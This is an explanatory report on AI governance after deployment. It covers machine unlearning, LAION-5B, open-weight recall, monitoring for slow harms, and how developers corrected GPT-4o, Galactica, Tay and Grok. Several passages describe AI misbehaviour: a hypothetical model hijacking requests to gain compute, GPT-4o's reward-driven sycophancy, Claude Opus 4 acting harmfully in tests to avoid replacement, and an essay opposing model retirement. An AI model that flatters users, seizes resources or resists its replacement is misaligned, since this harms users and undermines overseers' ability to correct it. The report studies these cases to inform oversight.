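With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining 5% of the models, deleting 20 records means retraining 64% on average, and deleting 100 means retraining more than 99%. Handling requests in batches helps, because the developer retrains each affected model only once per batch. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate, and running 20 models costs more than running one. Developers of large language models therefore rarely train this way, and a developer that did not split its data at the start cannot use the method later.

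Approximate methods begin with the finished model. The developer assembles a "forget set" of data to remove and a "retain set" that represents what the model should still know. In a common version, it then trains the model further to minimise

error on the retain set − λ × error on the forget set

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the forget set wrong, and λ controls the strength of that reward. A λ that is too small leaves the information in the model, while one that is too large also damages other knowledge, so a model made to forget one novelist may get worse at discussing others. Some methods instead train the model to answer that it does not know.

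In principle, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model behaves like one that was never trained on the data. With small models, researchers can check this directly by training one without the data for comparison. With a large model, that would require the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid, so they use indirect tests. They prompt the model for the removed material in several different ways and check that its other abilities are intact. They also compare its error on the removed records with its error on similar records it was not trained on. A much lower error on the removed records suggests that the model still retains information from them, and an oddly high one can reveal which records somebody tried to remove.

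A harder test is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge comes back faster than a new model could learn it. Approximate methods often fail this test. In studies published in 2025, researchers recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge with brief extra training, sometimes on unrelated text. Rounding the parameters, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware, could also restore it, possibly because unlearning changes the parameters so slightly that rounding cancels the change. *Position*, from April 2026, still cites technical limits as a reason for remedies that apply to the model itself.

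Hiding information may be enough for a hosted model if the developer doesn't let customers retrain it. The developer can also filter the model's answers. But anyone who has downloaded the model can retrain it and remove the filter. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better in tests, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

### LAION-5B

A defect in a widely shared dataset can spread to many models before anybody notices. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used it to download the images and train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion.

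In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included more than 3,200 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. His methods included comparing images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of the cases. LAION withdrew the dataset, removed 2,236 links with help from child-protection groups, and published the cleaned version in August 2024.

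LAION had now corrected its list. People who held the old one could compare the two and delete the entries LAION had removed, but LAION could not make them do so. Some had also downloaded the listed images, so they could possess illegal material without knowing it.

The models were even harder to correct. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report, Runway, which had published that version, removed it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Runway described the removal as the retirement of old research models. Other people's copies and modified versions remained in circulation.

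Sharding would not have saved much retraining here, because with more than 2,000 bad links scattered at random across 20 shards, every shard would almost certainly contain some. Removing the abuse images also might not stop a generator from producing new ones, since it might combine what it learned from legal pornography and from ordinary photos of children. Developers have to deal with that ability separately, for example by also leaving pornography out of the training data.

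### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Companies still release large models for download. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter model Large 4, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, pitching it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

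If either company found a serious fault, it could stop supplying the file but could not disable existing copies, because a downloaded model can run without a connection to its developer. Users can also fine-tune a copy (train it further for a particular purpose) and publish the result under another name. Others may then modify that version, so a fault can pass through several versions made by people who have never dealt with the original developer.

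Nobody could calculate a completion rate for a recall of downloaded models, because nobody knows how many copies exist. Some developers ask people to register before downloading, but this identifies only the first recipients, not anyone they passed the file to.

A developer might try to withdraw legal permission to use the model, but many open licences are irrevocable. Similarly, a company that had openly released a model before being ordered to delete it could truthfully swear that it had destroyed its own copies while thousands of others remained in use. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat such a company.

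Partial corrections are still possible. The developer can publish a notice on the model's page and email registered users, which should reach many businesses that want to behave responsibly. It can also release a patched version, but anyone who fine-tuned the old one then has to repeat that work and test the result, so some will put it off. A patch can also help attackers by showing them the flaw in copies that people have not replaced.

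Hosting sites can make a faulty model harder to find. Perez describes a similar approach in the European Court of Justice's *Google Spain* ruling of 2014, which required search engines to remove certain links from searches for a person's name while the original pages stayed online. It helps that a few large sites control much of the traffic, but those sites must also judge what to remove. A site can easily detect an exact copy of a model from the file's digital fingerprint. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so a site can find modified versions only by relying on what their makers disclose or by testing each suspect model.

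Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 would take up about a terabyte, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent machines or use a service that runs the model for them, and the service provider can stop offering the model or switch to a patched version. Amazon could do this for any copy of Ergo it hosts. It would be harder to stop a customer from privately running the old file on a rented machine, because providers do not normally inspect what customers run. Perez proposes giving authorities emergency power to order cut-offs by cloud providers, but this would not affect a small model that runs on a laptop.

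### The argument over releasing weights

Supporters of openness point out that outsiders can find faults only in what they can examine. Thiel could search the LAION-5B list, for example, because LAION had published it. Companies that keep their training data secret may have similar problems that no outsider can find. Publishing a model's parameters, often called its weights, lets researchers test whether unlearning worked, though it does not reveal the training data.

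A bad update to a hosted model can also affect every customer at once, whereas users of a downloaded model can keep the old version or move it to another provider. A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients might value that stability. Downloaded copies also protect users from sudden withdrawal, as when customers lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 after a US government order.

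The main argument against release is that the developer cannot undo it. A later release can often still provide the benefits of openness.

Staged release is meant to provide some of the benefits of both approaches. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then gives the weights to selected researchers, and publishes them only if no serious problem appears. In an early example, OpenAI staged the release by model size instead of access. Between February and November 2019, it released four progressively larger versions of its language model GPT-2, looking for misuse along the way.

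However, a hosted trial shows only what people do while the developer's safeguards are on, not what they could do after removing them. Developers therefore need to attempt harmful fine-tuning themselves before they publish the weights. Even then, a trial of a few months would miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

How much a delay achieves also depends on what people can already download. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on two coding tests, and the strongest open-weight models were already Chinese. Delaying Ergo would probably have done little to hinder someone looking for a model to misuse. The case for a staged release is much stronger when a model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers should be careful with this comparison, though, because each release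 raises the baseline for the next, and a company could call every step small while still helping to make a dangerous ability permanently available.

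## Monitoring AI for slow harms, from 2020

Even a careful trial before release cannot show how a model affects people who use it for years. Some users may come to depend on a chatbot for company, and employers may gradually hire fewer beginners. Such changes are likely to go unreported because they involve no sudden event, such as a crash or an illness. To find these harms, researchers need longitudinal monitoring, which means measuring the same people, workplaces or populations repeatedly over a long period.

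### What a long-term study needs

Researchers need to know who used which version of a model, and how much. A pharmacy records the drug and the dose, but someone may use one chatbot at work, another at home and a third inside a search engine without knowing which model produces the answers. Developers also replace their models often, so a person who keeps the same app for two years may use several versions. If that person becomes lonelier, researchers will find it hard to tell which version contributed.

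The study also has to measure an outcome, such as loneliness or employment, in the same way each time. A single survey can show that heavy users are lonely, but not whether they were lonely before they started. Ideally, researchers would take the first measurement before people begin using AI, but many adults already use it.

A comparison group is even harder to find. By early 2025 ChatGPT alone had more than 400 million weekly users, and people who avoid AI probably differ from them in age, work and outlook. Researchers can compare heavy users with light ones, though those groups differ too. When a feature is released in one country some months before another, they can also compare the two countries. But that comparison ends when the second country gets the feature, which may be long before a slow harm appears.

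Outsiders also need access to the data, because a developer has little incentive to look for harm in a product it sells. Merck's control over its Vioxx trials illustrates the danger.

### How large the study has to be

Many slow harms are ordinary problems that become slightly more common, and it takes a very large study to detect a slight increase. If p₁ is the yearly rate of harm without the model and p₂ is the rate with it, each group needs about this many people:

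n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

Suppose the share of people who suffer a harm each year rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The term in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0109 = 0.0208, and the denominator is 0.001², or one millionth, so each group needs about 163,000 people. About 1,630 people in a group that size would suffer the harm in a year without the rise, and researchers have to distinguish 163 extra cases from chance. Yet the same rise among 100 million users would harm 100,000 more people every year.

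A rise from 1% to 2% is ten times as large, and because the formula squares the difference, about 2,300 people per group are enough. Frequent updates and widespread use push the number the other way:

| Situation | Rates to tell apart | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The harm doubles | 1.0% and 2.0% a year | 2,300 |
| The harm rises by a tenth | 1.0% and 1.1% a year | 163,000 |
| The same rise, but each version lasts only a month | 0.083% and 0.092% a month | 2.0 million |
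| The same rise, but 80% of the comparison group use a similar model | 1.08% and 1.10% a year | 4.2 million |

A large developer has enough users for even the last row. What it usually lacks is a fair comparison group and any knowledge of what happens to users once they close the app. Other sources of evidence have different gaps:

| Source of evidence | Shows the model version? | Follows the same people? | Comparison group | Can outsiders use it? |
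|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Sometimes | No | None | Yes |
| Developers' usage analysis | Yes | Yes, on that developer's service | Other users | Seldom |
| User surveys | Seldom | Only if researchers ask them again | Light users or non-users | Often |
| Randomised trials | Yes | Yes, usually for weeks | Chosen by chance | Usually only the results |
| Population statistics | No | Sometimes | Jobs or places with less AI | Often |

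### Incident databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm involving AI. The database has the same weaknesses as voluntary reporting of drug reactions, and it is poorly suited to slow harms because an entry usually describes a particular event.

The database is more useful for finding out how failures come to light. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with its 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of systems already in use. They excluded deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. Internal monitoring had found only 24 of these (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had exposed the rest. The study found evidence of some recall, suspension or removal in 276 incidents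 (57.5%). Most of these actions came after the harm and under outside pressure.

The 5% figure probably understates how often companies find their own faults, since a company that quietly fixes a problem has no reason to publicise it. The 57.5% figure is also uncertain, because Mumtaz and colleagues used automated keyword searches of public reports, and an article about campaigners demanding a suspension could contain the same words as one about a company ordering one. They list a comparison with experts' judgments as future work.

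They also classed 77.1% of the incidents as failing to comply with the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor products after sale. That figure reflects a lack of public evidence more than lawbreaking. Many of the incidents happened before the Act existed or outside Europe, and most of the relevant duties did not yet apply.

The monitoring requirement was at least partly met in 87.5% of the incidents that internal monitoring had found, compared with 5.3% of the others. The comparison is partly circular, because the coding scheme used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. It is weak evidence that monitoring makes companies behave better in other ways.

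### What developers can learn from conversations

A developer can look for problems that nobody has reported. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier used a language model to check for one specific feature of a conversation, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The researchers kept only the resulting labels and did not read the conversations. This protected users' privacy but prevented them from seeing the context behind a surprising result.

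The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature for three months. Most rarely or never triggered the emotional classifiers, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average across all users would hide. Among people with enough days of data, signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most but increased for a few. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

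A survey alongside the analysis drew 4,076 responses. Respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests the labels measure something real. But the survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it could not reach people who had stopped using the service, perhaps because ChatGPT had upset them.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in each of the other two, with some overlap.

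OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that later figures might not be comparable. Suppose, for example, that 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags about 6,340 people, only 21% of whom are planning suicide. If engineers then cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, the number of flags falls by 16% even though no user's intentions have changed. To follow a trend through such a change, a developer would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a while.

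Even accurate figures would measure how many users were in distress, not how many ChatGPT had harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. Determining its effect would require information about what happened to them afterwards, and about similar people who did not use it.

### A month of chatbot use

Phang and colleagues' project also included a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Of those recruited, 981 finished, about 109 in each of the nine combinations.

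At the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so something else, such as the season or a holiday, could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for differences at the start. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and a break-up during the month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

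Random assignment was more informative about the voice feature. In ordinary use, most of the emotional classifiers were three to ten times as likely to flag a voice conversation as a text one. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. The likely explanation is that people who want such conversations choose voice. A developer with only the usage data might have blamed the feature and removed it. Voice users in the trial were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot, although that advantage shrank with heavier use.

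The trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Only 39% of the recruits finished, and those who left may have reacted differently. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change before then.

The trial was also too small to find a rare, severe harm. Comparisons between text and any one of the voices had roughly 330 people in each group. By the sample-size formula, a trial of that size could reliably detect an increase in a harm with a 1% background rate only if the rate rose to about 4.6%.

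### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Short experiments can also exaggerate a slow harm, because the effects they measure may fade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. It was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for charity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

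In those experiments, participants had a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

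The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political debate. This is a strong argument against extrapolating from one conversation to months of use, but it does not show that hidden persuasion is harmless. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. A shift of one point could also decide a close election if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction.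 A longer trial on several issues would show whether small effects add up or fade.

### Young workers' jobs

Nobody can randomly assign AI to an economy, so researchers studying jobs have to use population statistics. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

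A relative gap of 19% compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in less-exposed ones, so it is not the share of jobs that have disappeared. If exposed occupations went from 100 young workers to 89 while less-exposed ones went from 100 to 110, the gap would be 19%, because 89/110 is 0.81, but exposed employment would have fallen by only 11%.

Attributing the gap to AI means assuming that the two groups of occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel. Critics challenged the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the pattern is probably not an early effect of AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the rise may have hit some industries with many exposed jobs especially hard. The lack of a gap among experienced workers counts only somewhat against that explanation,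 because employers often respond to a downturn by hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. But interest rates rose in both countries in 2022, so these findings do not rule out higher rates as the cause.

Results for hiring and for total employment are also hard to compare. If a company with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 100 who leave each year, cutting its hiring by 10% reduces its headcount by only 1% in the first year. If fewer people leave, headcount may not fall at all. A study of headcount could therefore miss an early change that a study of hiring would detect.

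The studies also lack good records of which employers used AI and when they started. Researchers often combine employment data with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI or use of it, as Brookings, an American research institution, explains. A stronger study would link payroll records to the date each employer adopted a tool, then compare early adopters with similar companies that adopted it later. Companies do not choose those dates at random, but if hiring repeatedly fell after adoption, it would be much harder to blame interest rates.

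### Giving governments access to usage data

AI companies hold much of the missing information. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect some of it and link it to evidence of harm. Companies that host models could report how much each industry and region uses them. Companies that build applications could report what people use them for, such as therapy or screening job applicants, and share anonymised conversations from users who agree. Both could also report incidents, refused requests and closed accounts. A government could then check, for example, whether employment changed differently in regions that used more AI.

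Other industries offer precedents. Payment companies already give Britain's statistics office aggregated data, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office compel businesses to answer its surveys. Voluntary agreements are quicker to arrange, but the companies that share most may not be typical.

The privacy objection is serious, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and legal troubles. Removing names may not hide who wrote a conversation. Asking for consent helps, but Stein and colleagues point out that it produces a biased sample. People may also write differently if they know a government could read what they write. Totals by region or industry avoid most of the privacy risk but cannot show what happened to any one person.

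The FDA's Sentinel network offers a partial solution, in which each organisation would analyse its own records and return only totals. That would work well for comparing regions. Studying whether heavy chatbot use leads to depression would be harder, because someone would first have to match chatbot accounts to medical records. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree to the matching, but they would need very many to detect a small effect.

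Companies also object that usage figures would reveal trade secrets. Figures by industry could show a rival where demand is growing. However, Stein and colleagues warn that confidentiality in other industries has set commercial interests against public safety. Publishing the figures a year late would be a reasonable compromise. By then they would be less useful to competitors, and a year's delay matters little for a harm that takes five years to appear.

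The remaining objection is cost, since companies would have to prepare the data and governments would have to hire people to analyse them. Making companies pay for studies of their own products may produce poor research unless somebody independent runs it. Some requests could backfire, because a company that must report every case of misuse has a reason to look less carefully. It would make sense for a government to start with a few figures it already knows how to use, and ask for more once it has used them.

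The proposed list is preliminary and does not include the model version. Governments should add it, because otherwise they could detect a change in a harm but not connect it to an update. Even a complete list would not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers, since no company receives their usage data. For those users, researchers would still depend on surveys, volunteers and population statistics.

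## How developers correct the AI models they host, from 2022

When a hosted model has a fault, its developer can correct it for every user without them having to install anything. Meta did this in November 2022 by switching off the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after launching it. Meta had trained Galactica on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and promoted it as a tool for summarising research, solving maths problems and writing scientific code. Users soon found that it produced confident nonsense. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) report that when they asked Galactica about their own fields, it used the right jargon but got the details wrong. It also wrote an authoritative-sounding paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

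Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company removed the demo to avoid misleading people. She said Meta had meant Galactica as a research project and had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of it. The Galactica team kept the models available to researchers, according to its statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), and Snoswell and Burgess noted that anyone could still get the code.

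Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced made-up information, and kept it available. OpenAI's announcement clearly described the problem, whereas Meta had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use. Such a warning makes people more careful with the answers without making the model more accurate.

### A plan for correcting a released model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how a developer should prepare for faults that appear after release. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of its advice also applies to lesser harms. The advice has four stages, adapted from cybersecurity.

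During preparation, the developer lists the threats it expects and decides what evidence would trigger a correction and who may order one. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot safely lose the model, such as an emergency service, which might switch to an older model or to human operators. During monitoring, the developer regularly tests the released model, runs automated checks on prompts and answers, and reviews user reports and news coverage. In the execution stage, staff contain the harm, perhaps by closing an account, then work on the cause and alert customers and the authorities. During follow-up, they test the repair, decide whether to restore the service and find out why earlier checks missed the fault.

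The choice of trigger can affect how quickly a developer responds to a fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power, so 15% of answers have nothing to do with the question. An automatic rule cuts off most customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But software handles most of the answers and people see only about a tenth of the bad ones, so even if everyone who sees one complains, the complaint rate is only 1.5%. It reaches 3% about an hour later, when the fault has spread to 30% of answers. The head of the security team then shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep, which is possible only because the company had decided in advance who could do so.

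The mildest corrections affect particular users. A developer can block people who misuse a model, or admit only people it has approved, as OpenAI does with some cybersecurity tools, according to its *Changelog*. It can also limit how often people use the model. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts, and some customers use the extra capacity to run AI agents that help destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers.

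Developers can limit a model's features, for example by filtering out answers that look like malware, reducing the amount of text the model can take into account, or stopping customers from fine-tuning it. They can also forbid certain uses. In 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content, after some staff became worried about people's dependence on Replika, a companion app built on its technology (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). The most drastic correction is a shutdown, which can range from taking the model off the market to destroying it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic replies.

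Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because nobody had yet come to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once it was part of many other products. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

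The cause lay in how OpenAI trained the update. In the final stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In simplified form,

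score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.1 and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.54. If approval has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more common. The switch comes at a weight of about 0.43. Several changes that each look harmless can add up to a bad result in this way.

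OpenAI's pre-release tests covered subjects such as maths and coding, and its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that none of the tests OpenAI used to approve an update measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour had a section on avoiding it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

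OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's. Those who had the update preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The trial could hardly have caught the model's flattery, even with more users, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded too heavily.

OpenAI says expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had the warning it needed and gave more weight to the user figures. The company now says its decision to launch was wrong.

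Users complained as soon as the update was out. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. Late that night it made an interim fix to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

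The episode lasted about five days, far less than any recall of cars or drugs. But the rollback restored a version from late March that was also too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had blamed "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI went back to the most recent version rather than to one without the fault because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

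Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. Some of the crises might have happened anyway. Some of the conversations had started before the April update, which makes it harder to treat the problem as one bad release that OpenAI fixed within a week. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

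OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user ratings were good, to give more weight to its expert testers, and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

There is some evidence of improvement. In October 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which had replaced it as the default that August. They found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

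### Taking GPT-4o away

Many people disliked the safer model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. Old conversations ran on GPT-5 when users reopened them, as Willison (2025) describes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Users began protesting within hours, and OpenAI soon relented.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
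|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT |
| August 8 | Altman says it will return for subscribers |
| August 12 | It is back for all paying users, and Altman promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal |
| Late September | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT can switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user chose |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
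| February 13 | It leaves ChatGPT, except for some business customers |
| April 3 | Those customers lose it too |
| October 14 | OpenAI tells outside developers that they will lose it on January 14, 2027 |

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o in the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. About 13% described relying on it for work, and one user called it a partner in a creative business and said its sudden loss was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts and all used a protest hashtag, so they show the kinds of harm a withdrawal can do but not how many users were harmed.

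*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026, concludes that a technically better model may still be a poor replacement. A writer who has spent a year learning how to get good drafts from one model has to start again with the next. Wu also found that people objected to changes OpenAI made while GPT-4o was still available. Switching only sensitive conversations to another model was a more precise correction than removing GPT-4o, but users could end up talking to a model they had not chosen.

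OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o for good because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and it wanted to concentrate on newer models (OpenAI (2026)). The 0.1% understates demand, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Even that share could mean several hundred thousand people on a service with 800 million weekly users. Two weeks was also short notice after Altman's promise. OpenAI cited no urgent safety reason for the date, so it could probably have given people longer to adjust.

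Business users kept GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT for seven more weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers are getting three months' notice. OpenAI now promises them at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or the law requires faster retirement. Even with notice, developers could not fully preserve the model for its admirers. Wu points out that the latest fixed version OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024, and that OpenAI withdrew their access to the later ChatGPT version in February 2026.

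None of this means OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o unchanged. The warmth some people missed was hard to separate from the agreeableness that had harmed others, and someone who depended heavily on the model could have been harmed by it and still miss it. A developer in that position could keep offering the old model for a fixed period, with stronger safeguards, and help people move their work to a new one.

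### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

Anthropic has tried to make retirement reversible by promising, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, but keeping models available to users is much more expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number offered, so most retired models will remain in storage.

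The exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026 but kept available to paying users of its Claude app. Developers can also apply for access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* includes no such promise for other models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but it offers little help to people who depend on less popular models.

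Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so Anthropic does not solely control when people lose access to a model, even one it has saved. This divided control could also slow an urgent withdrawal, which is why O'Brien and colleagues want developers' contracts to require partners to carry out corrections.

The commitments also address models' possible aversion to being retired. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved harmfully to avoid being replaced when testers left it no ethical way to object. Anthropic is also unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally. It now interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, but does not promise to act on them. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs,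 Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that retiring a model that is averse to retirement is disrespectful to it. That argument depends on treating a model's statements about itself as evidence of real preferences, but Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias the answers.

### Grok's image tool

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a more piecemeal approach when people misused its chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

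On January 9, 2026, xAI began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in public replies on X. This reduced the number of people who could use Grok there to undress people in photographs, and paying users are easier to identify. But the restriction did not change what Grok would produce for subscribers, and everyone else could still use its separate app and website.

Five days later X announced a limit on the feature itself. The company said it had stopped Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Far fewer of the images then appeared in public, but the private chatbot still complied with most requests in tests by Reuters. Reporters gave it ordinary photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions.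 It complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) around the time of the announcement and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The test was so small that the drop could easily be due to chance.

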